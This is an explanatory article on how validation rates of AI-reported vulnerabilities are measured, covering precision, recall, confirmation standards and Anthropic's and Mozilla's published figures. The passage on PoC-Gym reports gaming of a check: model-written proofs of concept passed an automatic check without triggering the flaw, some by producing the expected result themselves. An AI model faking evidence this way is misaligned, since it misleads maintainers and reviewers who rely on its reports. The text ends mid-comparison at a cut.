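# Validation rates of vulnerabilities reported by AI: how they are measured and what they show about a model

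## What is a validation rate?

A validation rate is the share of reported software vulnerabilities that prove to be real when somebody checks them. If an AI system reports 50 flaws in a program, and a security researcher examines them all and finds that 45 are real, the validation rate is 90%. AI developers and security companies publish such figures for their systems, often under the name "true positive rate". Whether these figures measure how good a model is at finding vulnerabilities depends on what the fraction includes and leaves out.

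### From candidate to fix

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program leak data, run an intruder's code, stop working or do other harm. In a buffer overflow, for instance, the program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside and overwrites whatever lies next to it. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities, such as a misspelt menu item or, usually, a crash that only the program's administrator can cause.

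An AI system that searches code produces *candidates*, which are possible vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet. A candidate can be a crash the system caused by running the program, or only a hypothesis from reading the source code. A candidate becomes a *finding* when the system or its operator reports it as a vulnerability. Many systems discard some candidates before this point, and the validation rate excludes them.

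A language model on its own takes in a prompt and returns text. To work through a large codebase, it needs a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it code, tools and instructions and often filters its output. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the system takes in the current state (such as a file or a scanner's output), selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result before selecting the next. A published validation rate therefore measures the model and harness together, even when the headline names only the model.

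Findings then go to *triage*, in which people check them, remove duplicates and rank the rest by *severity*, a rating of the possible harm that is usually low, medium, high or critical. Severity is a judgement, so the model, an outside reviewer and the software's developers may rate the same flaw differently. The most persuasive evidence at this stage is a *proof of concept*, an input or procedure that triggers the flaw, such as a malformed image file that crashes the program that opens it. The *confirmation standard* is the test a finding must pass to count as real, such as a reproduced crash, a reviewer's verdict or acceptance by the people who maintain the software.

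The report goes to the software's *maintainers*, who decide whether and how to fix the flaw. In open-source projects, they may be a handful of volunteers. The finder customarily gives them a fixed period to respond before publishing the details. This is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey, not yet peer reviewed, by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities. A confirmed vulnerability may also receive a CVE number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a GHSA number from GitHub's Security Advisories, or both. Some flaws receive neither of these public identifiers because the maintainer ships a fix without publishing an advisory, so counting identifiers is a poor way to count real flaws.

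### Precision and recall

A finding that is real is a true positive (TP), and a finding that is not is a false positive (FP). A real flaw that the system does not report is a false negative (FN). Three standard quantities come from these counts.

Suppose a program contains 400 real flaws and a tool reports 100 findings, 90 of which are real. The tool has produced 90 true positives and 10 false positives, and the 310 real flaws it missed are false negatives.

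| Quantity | Formula | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of findings that are real | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Recall: the share of real flaws that the tool finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 400 = 22.5% |
| False discovery rate: the share of findings that are not real | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − precision | 10 / 100 = 10% |

Precision and recall have the same numerator but different denominators. A developer who works through the tool's report will be happy with it, since nine in ten entries deserve attention. But the program has another 310 flaws that the report doesn't mention, and these don't affect the precision, which would still be 90% if the program had contained 95 flaws or 40,000.

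Gaps of this size occur in practice. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, runs a benchmark on open-source projects whose flaws its researchers have already identified. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly to find the target flaws, had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 12.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a precision of 68.8% and a recall of 9.2%. Semgrep was comparing the models with its own product, so it had an interest in their recall being low, though it reports that it tuned the prompt to make them perform as well as it could. The exact figures also depend on its researchers' list of flaws. Still, a tool can miss most of the flaws in a project even when about seven in ten of its reports are correct.

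Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. Google's developer documentation gives the example of a spam filter, where raising the threshold for calling an email spam tends to reduce false positives but increase missed spam. Similarly, if the invented tool reported only the 20 vulnerabilities with the strongest evidence, and all 20 were real, its precision would rise to 100% and its recall would drop to 5%.

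At the other extreme is a tool that flags every place where a flaw of some type could occur. It misses no flaw of that type, and its precision equals the proportion of those places that are flawed, so precision depends on the code as well as the tool. In *Evaluating Bug Finders* (2015), Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues pointed out that when a test set pairs each vulnerable piece of code with its repaired version, about half of the places are vulnerable, and a tool that flagged all of them would score about 50% without distinguishing good code from bad. In real software, only a small fraction of similar places is vulnerable, and the same tool would score close to zero.

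### Two misleading names

In statistics and machine learning, "true positive rate" means recall. Google gives the formula as TP / (TP + FN), where the denominator is all the real cases, whether or not they were found. Reports on vulnerability disclosure use the term differently. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which accompanies the company's public record of the flaws its Claude models have found, defines the true positive rate as, of the findings that outside security firms reviewed, the share they confirmed as real. This denominator includes only reviewed findings, so the rate doesn't account for flaws that the models missed.

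A reader who has learned the textbook sense of "true positive rate" would take a rate of 90% to mean that the hypothetical tool had found 360 of the 400 flaws, when it had found 90.

Delaitre and colleagues called precision "the true-positive rate" before AI companies did, in a paper about conventional code-checking tools. Two of them, Aurelien Delaitre and Vadim Okun, also co-wrote the 2026 survey by Lbath and colleagues, which uses the term "precision".

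"False positive rate" has a different problem. It is defined as FP / (FP + TN), where TN is the number of true negatives, the harmless cases that the system correctly leaves alone. These are easy to count for a spam filter because emails are separate items. Code has no such natural unit, so the rate depends on what is counted. Suppose the invented program has 20,000 functions and each of the 400 flaws is in a different function. Then 19,600 functions are harmless, and ten false alarms, each in a different harmless function, give a false positive rate of about 0.05%. If the program has a million lines and each flaw or false alarm takes up one line, counting lines instead lowers the rate to about 0.001%. One could also count pairs of functions or possible inputs, and so make the rate as small as one likes without changing the tool or its report.

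When a vendor quotes a false positive rate for vulnerability findings, it nearly always means the false discovery rate, which is the share of findings that are wrong. For example, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports a true positive rate of 14% and a false positive rate of 86% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and rates of 18% and 82% for OpenAI's Codex. Each pair adds up to 100% because both rates use the number of findings as the denominator. Claude Code had 46 real findings out of 330, and Codex had 21 out of 115. Under the textbook definitions, the pairs would add up to 100% only by coincidence, since the true positive rate is a share of the real flaws and the false positive rate is a share of the harmless cases. In textbook terms, 14% and 18% are the agents' precision, and their recall is unknown.

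Other uses are harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced the research preview of Codex Security, a tool that scans code repositories for flaws, it wrote that "false positive rates on detections" had fallen by more than 50%. The phrase "on detections" suggests the false discovery rate. Even so, halving that rate could mean that precision rose from 20% to 60% or from 90% to 95%, and readers can't tell which without the starting rate.

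### The checked sample and the whole output

Precision is a property of everything a system puts forward. It covers all the findings, including those that nobody has looked at, and for a system that produces thousands of them it is usually unknown. The validation rate is what people observe when they check some of the findings:

validation rate = findings confirmed as real / findings checked

Suppose a reviewer has time to check only 20 of the invented tool's 100 findings, and confirms 19. The validation rate is 95%, while the precision is still 90%. A different 20, reviewed just as correctly, might have given 17 confirmations, for a rate of 85%. Both rates are estimates of the precision, and their reliability depends on how many findings the reviewer checks and how they pick them.

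The validation rate equals the share of findings that are real when reviewers check every finding and judge each one correctly. Semgrep's 2025 study came close to this, as its researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested many of them on the running applications. Some of their verdicts could still have been wrong. Many of the findings about missing permission checks looked correct at first, but testing brought the validation rate for that type of flaw "much lower". A reviewer who only read the reports would have calculated a higher rate for the same findings.

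A validation rate therefore carries two conditions with it, the sample and the confirmation standard, and a bare percentage states neither.

### Why developers publish precision

Someone deciding whether to rely on a tool wants to know its recall at least as much as its precision, but recall is harder to measure. Checking the tool's findings is enough to compute its precision on real software. Computing recall requires knowing how many flaws the software contains, including those that no person or tool has noticed.

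According to Delaitre and colleagues, a perfect test for a bug-finding tool would use code that resembles real software, contains enough flaws for meaningful statistics, and has flaws that are all known. No such code exists, they wrote, and creating it "would consume immense resources". Testers can have any two of these properties. Large production programs are realistic and contain many flaws, but nobody has the full list, so by the paper's account testers can compute precision on them but not recall. Small artificial programs with planted flaws permit both calculations but lack realism. Programs with publicly recorded vulnerabilities are realistic and come with a list of flaws, but the list is short.

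Researchers have tried to get around this by planting flaws in real programs. NIST did so in its 2018–2023 evaluation of code-checking tools, which also used existing bugs from bug trackers and a public vulnerability database. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) report in *SATE VI Report* that the tools found injected and existing bugs at different rates, and conclude that the quality of the injected bugs had to improve. Recall measured on planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to recall on flaws that programmers introduce by accident. Known bugs are also a limited test, because they include only those that somebody has managed to find.

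Lbath and colleagues grade the correctness of AI systems by precision for the same reason. Every result that a system delivers can be checked, whereas the flaws it misses in real software are unknown. They add that precision is a good proxy for how much human review the results still need. Both points are sound, and they explain why even a developer with nothing to hide would publish its precision. Semgrep's measurements also show AI systems doing much better on precision than on the share of real flaws they find.

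### False alarms and the shortage of checkers

Interest in validation rates is older than AI. Static analysers, which examine source code without running it, have long had a reputation for false alarms, partly for a mathematical reason. Static analysis is in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every possible program. Analysers have to approximate, so they sometimes report flaws in correct code and sometimes miss real ones. Delaitre and colleagues noted that when false reports pile up, annoyed assessors turn off the rules that produce them, and the tool then misses the real flaws those rules would have caught. In their tests, three of four analysers had a precision of about 90% on artificial Java programs, but precision was generally lower on two real applications.

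Conventional tools left human experts to sort the real flaws from the false alarms, and AI systems have made that work much harder to keep up with. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates in open-source software, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic (2026) calls human triage the rate-limiting step. When most candidates are unreviewed, the validation rate of the reviewed ones is the main basis for guessing how many of the others are real and for deciding whether a maintainer should spend time on them. A project that receives 1,000 findings will investigate 100 false alarms if precision is 90%, but 860 if it is the 14% that Semgrep measured for Claude Code in 2025.

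## Who decides that a reported vulnerability is real?

Whoever chooses the confirmation standard strongly influences the validation rate. The table lists the usual standards, starting with the one that depends most on the AI system itself.

| Standard | What a pass shows | What can pass wrongly | What can fail wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own recheck | The model reached the same verdict twice | Any mistake it makes twice | Real flaws that it dismisses on the second look |
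| A reproduced crash or proof of concept | The program misbehaves on a particular input | Harmless crashes, errors in the test set-up, fake proofs | Flaws that cause no crash or are hard to trigger |
| An outside reviewer's verdict | A specialist who did not build the system agrees | Behaviour that the project intends or guards against elsewhere | Flaws that only someone who knows the project would recognise |
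| The maintainer's acceptance | The people responsible for the code agree | Bugs that they call vulnerabilities to be safe | Real flaws in reports that nobody answers |
| A released patch | The maintainer thought the code worth changing | Ordinary bugs and precautionary changes | Real flaws that are waiting for a fix or will never get one |
| A CVE or GHSA | Somebody published a record of the flaw | Records that later turn out to be wrong | Flaws that the maintainer fixed without an advisory |

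Standards further down the table are more independent of the developer, but they also measure different things, so the last is not a stricter version of the first. Running a proof of concept tests whether something goes wrong in the program. A maintainer also decides whether the problem matters, and a CVE record exists only if somebody chooses to publish one.

### The model's own recheck

Many systems have the model, or a second model, check each candidate again before reporting it. This takes little work, but the second check can repeat the first mistake or add a new one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a flaw in an Android kernel driver that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had missed. A nearby check in the code made it look safe, but a negative number supplied by the user could turn into a positive limit and cause an overflow. The vendor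 had already patched the flaw. The researchers tried several models as filters, and all of them rejected some confirmed bugs. Rejecting a real flaw lowers recall, which the validation rate does not measure.

Models judge findings more accurately when they can compare them with a known answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether findings matched vulnerabilities already on record and agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50. The model rejected the other two, which the humans accepted. *Beyond True or False* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the explanations in model-written vulnerability reports matched reference explanations. Two of the researchers rechecked 400 of its verdicts and found that 9.0% of the "mismatch" verdicts and 1.5% of the "match" verdicts were wrong. GPT-5 had also written the reference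 explanations, which may have made its task easier.

Both judges were more likely to reject something correct than to accept something wrong, which hurts precision less than the reverse would. But the judges had an answer key, and a model rechecking a new candidate does not, so these error rates may not apply to it.

### A reproduced crash or proof of concept

Running the program to test a suspected flaw filters out many speculative reports. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find flaws by reading code, but false positives made this impractical on a large scale. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), systems that could write and run their own tests completely changed the situation.

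Testers still have to decide which crashes count. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for bug discovery, accepts almost any crash in the tested software or the libraries it uses, including failed assertions. An assertion is a check that stops the program when something the programmer assumed was impossible happens. Stopping may be the safe response, so a failed assertion can be a real bug with no security consequence.

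Other crashes are caused by the test code rather than by a bug in the tested software. A library can't run on its own, so a tester needs a small program, called a test driver here, to pass inputs to it. Specialists call this program a fuzz harness, but it is unrelated to the harness around a model. If the driver misuses the library, the library may crash even though its code is correct.

This often happens when models write the drivers. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that a system called HarnessAgent produced 15 true positives and 43 false crashes across 11 projects. Many of the false crashes occurred because drivers called internal functions at the wrong time or passed them impossible arguments. A developer who counted every crash as a bug would report a validation rate of 100%, but only 15 of the 58 crashes, or 26%, were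 true positives.

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to 94% of crashes were false. Its researchers contacted the maintainers of 50 projects that use OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source software, and found that the maintainers' main concern was trust. The maintainers had received many reports in which the error trace was convincing but the fault was in the fuzz driver.

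A proof of concept can also be fake. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes model-written proofs that passed an automatic check without triggering the flaw. Some produced the expected result themselves, and some attacked their own imitation of the vulnerable code. Others used the library as its developers intended and happened to get the output the check required. A reviewer therefore has to read the proof as well as run it.

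Crash detectors can also make the opposite error and miss a real flaw, because some flaws don't cause a crash. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoices, for example, keeps running normally. In one Firefox bug that Mozilla published, a compromised part of the browser could make a more privileged part decode any image. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a flaw, and Mozilla describes the reasoning involved as difficult to automate. A test driver can hide a flaw too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* explains that a model that wrongly treats an input as impossible may write a driver that never tries it.

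### An outside reviewer

A reviewer can ask whether an attacker could supply the input that triggers a reported flaw, and whether the result would do any harm. Lbath and colleagues count a discovery as correct if the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms it. They also grade the evidence. E1 is a result that the system's builder reports, E2 is a report with details that others can check, such as named targets or advisories, and E3 is a result that an independent party has confirmed. Under this scheme, a security firm's verdict counts as much as a maintainer's. That seems right for deciding whether a flaw exists, but more doubtful for deciding whether it matters, which may depend on how people use the software and what the project promises them.

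Reviewers also make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that the firms it employs may have wrongly confirmed some findings and wrongly rejected others. One way to gauge reliability is to have two people judge the same items separately and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, though. If two reviewers each accept 90% of findings at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

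kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the reviewers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

In *DREA* (2026), two security researchers with more than five years' experience judged a model's reasoning about vulnerabilities it had correctly detected. They agreed on 92% of cases, for a kappa of 0.84. In the code-auditing study, the two annotators who matched findings to known vulnerabilities agreed on all 50. *CheckerBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with the majority verdict of three people on 600 judgements, some about whether a warning was a false alarm. They agreed on 556, or 92.7%. Agreement expected by chance was 50.6%, so kappa was 0.85.

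These are good scores, but none of the three studies measured how often two security firms agree on the same newly reported flaws, which is the kind of agreement that matters most for a published validation rate. Two reviewers can also agree because they made the same mistake.

How much reviewer error distorts the rate depends on the precision of the findings. Let *p* be the precision, *r* the share of real findings that reviewers reject, and *a* the share of false findings that they accept. Then, on average:

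validation rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Lenient reviewing inflates the validation rate of a poor system far more than that of a good one. Suppose reviewers reject 5% of the real findings and accept 20% of the false ones. If 90% of a system's findings are real, the reviewers will report a validation rate of 87.5%, which is close. If 14% are real, they will report 30.5%, more than twice the true figure, because there are so many false findings for them to accept.

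### The maintainer's acceptance

Maintainers know things that an outside reviewer may not. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, lists several questions they can answer, including whether an attacker can reach the code and whether somebody has already found the flaw. The list is in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), his critique of the results of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vulnerability-finding programme.

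On HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, the companies' own programmes decide whether a reported flaw is real. Lbath and colleagues report that these programmes judged 72% of 886 closed reports from XBOW, an autonomous AI agent, to be genuine. The figure leaves out reports that were still open.

Maintainers can accept a report but reject parts of it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined how open-source maintainers respond to bug reports and found that they rejected 32.65% of the technical claims and 33.76% of the proposed fixes in reports they had confirmed as valid. They also rejected 23.53% of AI-generated procedures for reproducing a bug, compared with 5.14% of other procedures, though the first figure is based on only 34 procedures. A validation rate that counts whole reports would miss these errors, because a report of a real flaw would count as valid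 even if its explanation was wrong and its proposed fix was useless.

A maintainer may accept a report without establishing how an attack would work. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when it shows recognisable symptoms, such as memory errors reported by the tool AddressSanitizer, and assumes that any bug with these symptoms could be exploitable with enough effort. It generally doesn't build an exploit to check. This approach lowers the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug and leaves more time for fixing, but it also means that Mozilla's verdict on such bugs rests largely on a reproduced crash.

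### Patches and public identifiers

A patch is stronger evidence that a vulnerability is real than a polite reply, because it takes effort. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable proxy for impact than its true positive count, though it notes that the patch count lags behind. But a patch shows only that someone thought the code was worth changing. Mozilla fixes many low-severity bugs for correctness or as an extra layer of defence, and a patch count would include them.

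Patches are also a poor test of findings that nobody has had time to fix. Garrity questioned Anthropic's true positive rate partly because the company's public ledger in September 2026 contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is a fair reason to question the rate, but it doesn't show that the rate was wrong. Anthropic says a withdrawn entry may be a retraction, a duplicate of a known issue, or an entry it replaced after editing the details. The count of fixed findings also leaves out real flaws that were still awaiting a patch.

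A count of identifiers misses flaws fixed without an advisory, and one identifier does not always correspond to one flaw. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs found by its own staff and tools under three CVE numbers, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Conversely, Anthropic's list of CVEs contains at least four findings with two CVE numbers each, including a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system listed as both CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386.

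### Real bugs that may not count

Many disputes about validation rates concern findings that describe the code correctly. The simplest case is a bug with no security impact. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, reviewed five findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and found that one was a bug but not a vulnerability. Such a report can be useful, but it shouldn't count as a confirmed vulnerability.

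A flaw is harder to classify when attackers can't reach it. For example, a function might overflow when it receives more than 1,000 characters, in a program that never passes it more than 500. A tester who calls the function directly will reproduce the crash every time, although no user of the program can cause it. The flaw could still become dangerous if a programmer later raised the 500-character limit. A reviewer and a maintainer might therefore reasonably disagree about whether to treat it as a vulnerability.

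A related dispute concerns the project's *threat model*, its assumptions about what an attacker can do and what the software should withstand. Firefox runs the code that displays web pages in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain any damage. Mozilla wants to know about escapes from the sandbox even though an attacker would first need another flaw to take control inside it. When a model looks for such escapes, Mozilla lets it alter Firefox's source code to imitate an attacker who already has that control, provided the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. A project with a different threat model could reject a similar demonstration of an escape because it works only on a modified copy of the program.

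Duplicate findings describe real flaws but give the maintainer no new information. Garrity identified 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A system can also report the same flaw several times, which distorts the validation rate. If six of ten findings describe the same real flaw and the other four are false, the validation rate is 60%. Counting the repeated flaw once leaves one real finding out of five, or 20%.

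When maintainers mark a finding "won't fix", they are deciding not to act on it, which is often weak evidence of whether the report was accurate. Anthropic counts both duplicates and "won't fix" findings as true positives. That is defensible for measuring how often the model describes code correctly, but not for measuring how many new problems it helps maintainers solve. The best solution is to publish the number of findings in each category, so that readers can calculate the rate that suits their purpose.

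### One set of Firefox reports, several rates

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work with Mozilla in early 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for new flaws. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. One Anthropic researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues confirmed it, and the team sent Mozilla a report with a proposed patch. By then, Claude had found another fifty inputs that crashed the browser.

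Mozilla's staff then got in touch. After discussing the process and seeing a few more validated flaws, they encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, even when it wasn't sure that a crash had security implications. Claude scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files in all, and Anthropic submitted 112 unique reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs and rated 14 of those vulnerabilities high severity. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, Anthropic also discovered 90 other bugs.

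| What counts as confirmed | Reports | Share of the 112 reports |
|---|---|---|
| A high-severity vulnerability | 14 | 12.5% |
| A vulnerability with a CVE | 22 | 19.6% |
| Any real bug, by Mozilla's count | 112 | 100% |

The 100% figure depends on taking Mozilla's phrase "90 other bugs" literally, since neither company published a verdict on each report. Counting only patched reports as valid would give a figure in between. Mozilla wrote that it had fixed most of the 90, so more than 60% of the reports led to a patch. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* describes the roughly 90 other reports as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors. Many of the lower-severity ones were failed assertions.

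Mozilla had asked for unvalidated crashes, so the 19.6% does not mean that Anthropic had neglected to check its work. Nor does it mean that four in five reports were false alarms. Mozilla could process the crashes quickly because they came with minimal test cases, and it had enough engineers to treat the influx like an incident response. A small project might have been much less pleased to receive 112 reports on the same terms.

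The CVE figure also depends on how Mozilla assigns CVE numbers. Mozilla gave each of the externally reported flaws its own number, but it groups those found internally. If it had grouped Claude's 22 vulnerabilities under a single number, the ratio of CVEs to reports would have been 0.9%.

### The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities without a rate

In April 2026, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, rightly called this "an extraordinary number", but a validation rate cannot be calculated from it.

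The 271 bugs are the findings that remained after Mozilla's filtering. Mozilla had built its own system, which ran many copies of the model in parallel, each searching one assigned file and testing its ideas by running code. Mozilla's process also removed duplicates and triaged the rest before engineers wrote fixes. Mozilla published the severity of the 271 bugs (180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low), but not how many findings its staff had rejected. The announcement is therefore compatible with a validation rate of about 90%, if staff looked at 300 findings, or 10%, if they looked at 2,710.

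The 271 are also hard to compare with the 22 from Firefox 148. They include 11 bugs that Mozilla rated low, a rating for bugs that are far from harming users, such as a safe crash. Similar bugs in the earlier batch may be among the 90 that received no CVE. The model, the surrounding system and the amount of searching had changed too. The larger number is good evidence that the later effort found many more flaws, but it doesn't show whether a typical finding was more likely to be real.

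### Why attacks don't test validity

People sometimes judge AI findings by whether attackers use them. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers are known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. Garrity compiled the set from his own record of Anthropic's disclosures and from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, then compared it with VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

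An attack that uses a flaw proves that the flaw is real, but the lack of an attack is very weak evidence that it isn't. The exploitation rate for all vulnerabilities in the same period was about the same, and the nearly 99% that weren't exploited are not presumed to be false. Garrity concludes that AI-discovered flaws don't appear to be inherently more likely to attract attacks than others, but this doesn't establish whether they are real. His set was also drawn from publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so it leaves out most of the findings that reviewers had already rejected and can't show how common those were.

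Attackers choose flaws that are useful to them. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. A flaw in an obscure file converter may be just as real but never interest an attacker. Evidence of attacks also tends to arrive late, and because people look for flaws in order to patch them before attackers can use them, a flaw that is found and patched quickly may never be exploited.

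Anthropic's experiment with Firefox also shows that a model can find a flaw and still fail to exploit it. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities they had reported and asked it to write working exploits. After several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 in total, it succeeded in two cases, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox. Mozilla had nonetheless rated 14 of the flaws as high severity, and it fixed them all.

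## How does the largest public record arrive at its rate?

Anthropic's record of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software consists of a dashboard of totals, a glossary, and a ledger that lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. The latest update, of 2 November 2026, gives a true positive rate of 94.2%. The easiest way to understand that figure is to follow a finding from the model to the patch.

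### From candidate to advisory

Anthropic's count of candidates includes every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produces, before any triage. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search worked in April. Many copies of Claude Mythos Preview examined a project in parallel, each concentrating on a different file. They read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to test them.

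Anthropic then sends the candidate to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the bug, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If the bug is real, the firm writes a report for the project's maintainers. The true positive rate depends only on the firm's verdict.

In the later stages, "disclosed" means that the maintainers have received a private report, though the public may not know about the flaw. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied, so a reply rejecting the report would count. "Patched" means that the project released a fix after receiving the report, even if nobody replied and few users have installed it. The last stage is a CVE or GHSA number. A flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, reached this stage. It let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and it became public as CVE-2026-5194 after the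 maintainers fixed it.

Anthropic reports some findings directly to maintainers without going through the firms, and warns that these may include false positives. In May, it labelled them as reports sent at the maintainers' request. By November it had dropped those words from the label, and it now describes a maintainer's request as one of the situations in which it reports directly.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
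|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| **True positive rate** | **90.8%** | **94.2%** |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories or identifiers | 88 | 733 |

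The two figures in the last row count different things. The May figure counts advisories for patched flaws. The November figure counts every CVE and GHSA number issued for findings in the ledger, patched or not, and a single finding can have one of each, so there can be more identifiers than patches.

Two other figures are easy to misread. The share of reports that maintainers had replied to is unrelated to the true positive rate and doesn't confirm it. The two were close in May, at 91% and 90.8%, but by November the share with replies had fallen to 71%, although the true positive rate had gone up. The number of projects that had received reports, 281, is also smaller than the number the model had scanned, which was more than 1,000 according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) wrongly describes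 the 23,019 candidates as coming from 281 projects.

### What counts towards the 94.2%

The November rate is 6,009 divided by 6,376, and the 6,009 includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings. Anthropic says that it relies on the firms for this count and that maintainers tell it only later which bugs they intend to fix.

A small test shows how much the rate can depend on how duplicates are counted. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings to open-source maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other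 findings, and one was invalid. The dashboard's definition counts duplicates as valid, so the rate would be 96 out of 97, or 99.0%. A maintainer who wanted only new problems would count 85, or 87.6%.

This gap may widen. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders are finding the same bugs more often, because a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. A bug that someone else has already reported still counts as a true positive, so the rate could stay above 90% even if maintainers already knew about a growing share of the bugs.

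The calculation excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported directly, though they make up 63% of everything that maintainers had received by November. They also seem to be a different sort of finding from those that people had reviewed. Anthropic's model had rated 175 (16%) of the 1,129 direct reports in May as high or critical, compared with 1,752 of the roughly 1,900 reviewed findings. So a maintainer who receives an unreviewed report can't assume that it has a 94% chance of being right.

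Anthropic had sent reviewed reports for 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings, less than a third. Some of the rest presumably needed no report because the flaw was already known, but Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report many of the bugs it has confirmed. For those bugs, a firm's verdict is the only human judgement so far, and the code's maintainers have not had a chance to disagree.

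### The November correction

Some of the duplicates repeated Anthropic's own earlier reports. When many copies of a model search the same program, two of them can reach the same bug from different files, and their reports may look like separate problems. Anthropic found that this had happened on a large scale among the findings it had already reported. In the November update, it marked the repeats as duplicates in the ledger and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn. As a result, the totals for all reports to maintainers, direct reports, and acknowledged reports were lower than on 2 October.

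Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reported that maintainers had requested and received about 5,000 unreviewed reports by early October. The November total for direct reports was 3,225. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the November ledger contained 1,654 duplicates, nearly a quarter of its 7,349 entries. That many duplicates could explain most of the fall.

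Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but maintainers had already received the repeats and had to work out for themselves that two reports described one bug. The correction also affects the total of 37,966 candidates. Each candidate is a distinct crash or hypothesis, and several may have the same cause, so there would be fewer bugs than candidates even if every candidate were correct.

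### Why the rate rose

The rates of 90.8% in May and 94.2% in November describe different sets of findings, so the increase does not by itself show that Claude became more accurate. The May figures covered only Claude Mythos Preview. The November figures combine it with other models of its class and other Claude models, and they include findings from as early as November 2025, three months before Anthropic began using Mythos Preview for this work. Anthropic said in May that it triaged some findings itself, but its November description mentions only the outside firms.

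An update between the two gives further reason for doubt. EconoTimes puts the 26 August figures at 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed, or 91.4%.

| | 26 August | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 5,008 | 6,376 | +1,368 |
| Confirmed | 4,576 | 6,009 | +1,433 |
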